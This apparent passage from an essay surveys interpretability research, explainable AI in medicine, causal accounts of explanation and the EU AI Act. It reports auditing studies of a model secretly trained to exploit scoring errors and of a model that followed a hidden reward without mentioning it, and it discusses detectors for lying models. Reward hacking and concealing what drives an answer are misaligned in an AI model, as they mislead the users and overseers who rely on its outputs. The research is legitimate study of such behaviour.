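The DeepMind team responded to the disappointing results by changing how it measures progress. It now chooses concrete tasks related to a safety goal and tries the simplest methods first, instead of aiming for complete reverse-engineering (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

Sparse autoencoders are the team's main example of what went wrong. Through much of 2024, the team judged them by how closely they reconstructed a model's activations with a small number of features. That measure didn't show whether the features were useful. The team then tested a prediction that classifiers built from these features would work better on unfamiliar data, which proved largely false. The autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as the directions for recognizing a name.

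This standard allows interpretability to succeed without a full explanation. For example, Goodfire's use of probes as training rewards reduced false claims, although nobody knew why the model failed to use the information the probes read on its own. But such successes also support part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's case, since a probe is a fairly simple reading of a model's representations and doesn't reveal a mechanism.

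The team argues that understanding can itself be the task. Researchers who think they know why a model deceives people should be able to find a small change to the prompt that stops it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test of this kind by giving AI agents a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. For instance, the model added chocolate to recipes. Agents with natural language autoencoders could find the root cause of this behavior without seeing the training data, but sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

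The result depended on the layer the researchers examined. Descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific habits but not their common cause, which *Interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* counts as a false negative. When the agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained documents about the scoring errors, they did well without reading any activations.

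A concrete task can also be misleading. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but would miss models that lie without writing them.

### Explanations that don't reveal errors

Medicine has had a similar debate for longer, and people there have tested explanations on the clinicians who would use them. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that explanations can't show whether a model is right about a particular patient, and recommend thoroughly validating the model's performance instead. For example, a heat map might highlight part of a lung on an X-ray that the model has labeled as pneumonia. The doctor still doesn't know whether the model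 responded to signs of disease or to something irrelevant in the same area, and may assume that it relied on the signs a doctor would look for.

Harvard Medical School reports research in which heat maps did worse than human clinicians and needed further refinement. *To explain or not to explain?*, on medical decision support, cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognize.

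In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply that the problem mostly affects data such as images, where a single pixel has no meaning. When a model uses a patient's record, an explanation might point to blood glucose and body mass index, and a doctor can judge whether these are sensible reasons. They also see no need to choose between explanation and validation. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, so developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial begins.

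Language models are more like the images than the records because a single entry in the residual stream has no obvious meaning, and a feature labeled "coffee" may respond to beans instead. Natural language descriptions are as easy to read as a patient's record, but they can contain false details, so a reader may trust them too much.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that an explanation added afterwards must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the model in every case, people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

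Rudin therefore wants developers to build models that people can understand directly. She argues that this would not make models less accurate when the data has meaningful entries. In one of her examples, a few rules based on age, sex and previous offenses predict a defendant's rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use for this purpose. Many people assume that understandable models are less accurate, an objection that Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard also describe in the debate about medical AI.

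A short list of rules can't answer arbitrary questions in fluent English, so the argument doesn't transfer easily to language models. Steerling-8B is an attempt to apply the idea using named concepts, but in Basu and colleagues' medical experiment, its hazard concepts were no more useful for correcting errors than random ones. A model may not use a concept as its name suggests. The DeepMind team also sees no sign that models built to be understood will become cheap enough to compete with the most capable ones.

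Rudin's advice may still apply to parts of a system. A hospital could calculate a patient's risk with a simple published score and use a language model only to put the result into words.

### Does steering a model explain it?

These disputes partly depend on what counts as an explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should examine their assumptions about explanation as well as the models. In one influential account, *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that explaining an outcome means showing how it would have changed if something else had been different. To test an explanation, researchers intervene to change the supposed cause in a way that affects the outcome only through that cause.

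A barometer shows why prediction isn't enough. A falling needle is good evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down won't cause one, because it's the drop in air pressure that explains both the needle's fall and the storm.

A probe reading on its own may predict that an answer is false, but it doesn't show that changing the activations would have changed the answer. When Galeone and colleagues removed the direction that detected invented names, Gemma's output hardly changed. On Woodward's account, then, the reading doesn't explain the answer. It also doesn't meet the definition that Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose for the field in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, because they require explanations to be causal and falsifiable. A reading can still be a useful warning, as a barometer reading is for sailors.

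Successful steering does better, because it answers at least one question about what would happen if something changed. If adding a vector makes a model abstain more, researchers know something about what affects abstention. That makes it a partial explanation, but usually a shallow one:

- The push may work by another route. A steering vector usually changes several things at once, so the effect may not come from the property in its name. Wang and Veitch could steer towards truthfulness just as well through some randomly chosen attention heads.
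- The effect may hold only within a narrow range. Hewitt built a vector that steered a model towards different tasks at different strengths.
- It explains the steered answer, which may have little to do with the original error. Aspirin relieves a headache, but a lack of aspirin didn't cause it.

To explain the original error, researchers need to show that the model was already using the direction. One way is to remove the direction from an ordinary run and see whether the error disappears. The DeepMind team mentions the claim that a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. If that is true, the model should comply once the direction is removed, so continued refusals would count against the claim.

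Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested some of their descriptions by intervention. When Claude was writing a rhyme for "grab it", the description at the end of the line suggested that it planned to use "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. "Rabbit" disappeared at high enough strengths, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering worked only about half the time.

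The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the push may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the instructions offered a reward for even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers more often than with a random push. This is better evidence that the description had identified a cause of the answer. However, the behavior was fragile and apparently couldn't be reproduced in the version that outside developers use.

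### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets rules on both accuracy and transparency for high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's credit, screen job applicants or prioritize emergency patients. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it sometimes invents a birthday. (The rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in 2025.)

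Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout a system's life. It sets no minimum figure, but the provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that was measured. The stated figure can still have the same problems as any benchmark, such as test questions or a scoring rule that favor the product.

Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organizations that use them "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must cover the system's limits and foreseeable risks. They must describe any features that help explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider might therefore comply with clear documentation and a well-tested confidence score, without knowing which activations led to an answer.

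Article 14 adds a requirement for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. This lets them control whether anyone acts on an output, but the article doesn't require a way to steer the model towards a better one.

Article 86 comes closest to a right to an explanation. It covers most of the high-risk uses the Act lists. It applies when a decision based on a system's output has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, and that person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization that made the decision must explain its main elements and the system's role in it. A bank would have to tell a rejected applicant how it used a credit score and what counted against the application, but not how the model's layers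 produced the score.

The Act therefore requires both explanation and control, but mostly at the level of the whole system and the people who run it. A hospital could probably meet these requirements with a fine-tuned model whose internals nobody understands, if the model's accuracy is well documented and staff can interpret and overrule its output.
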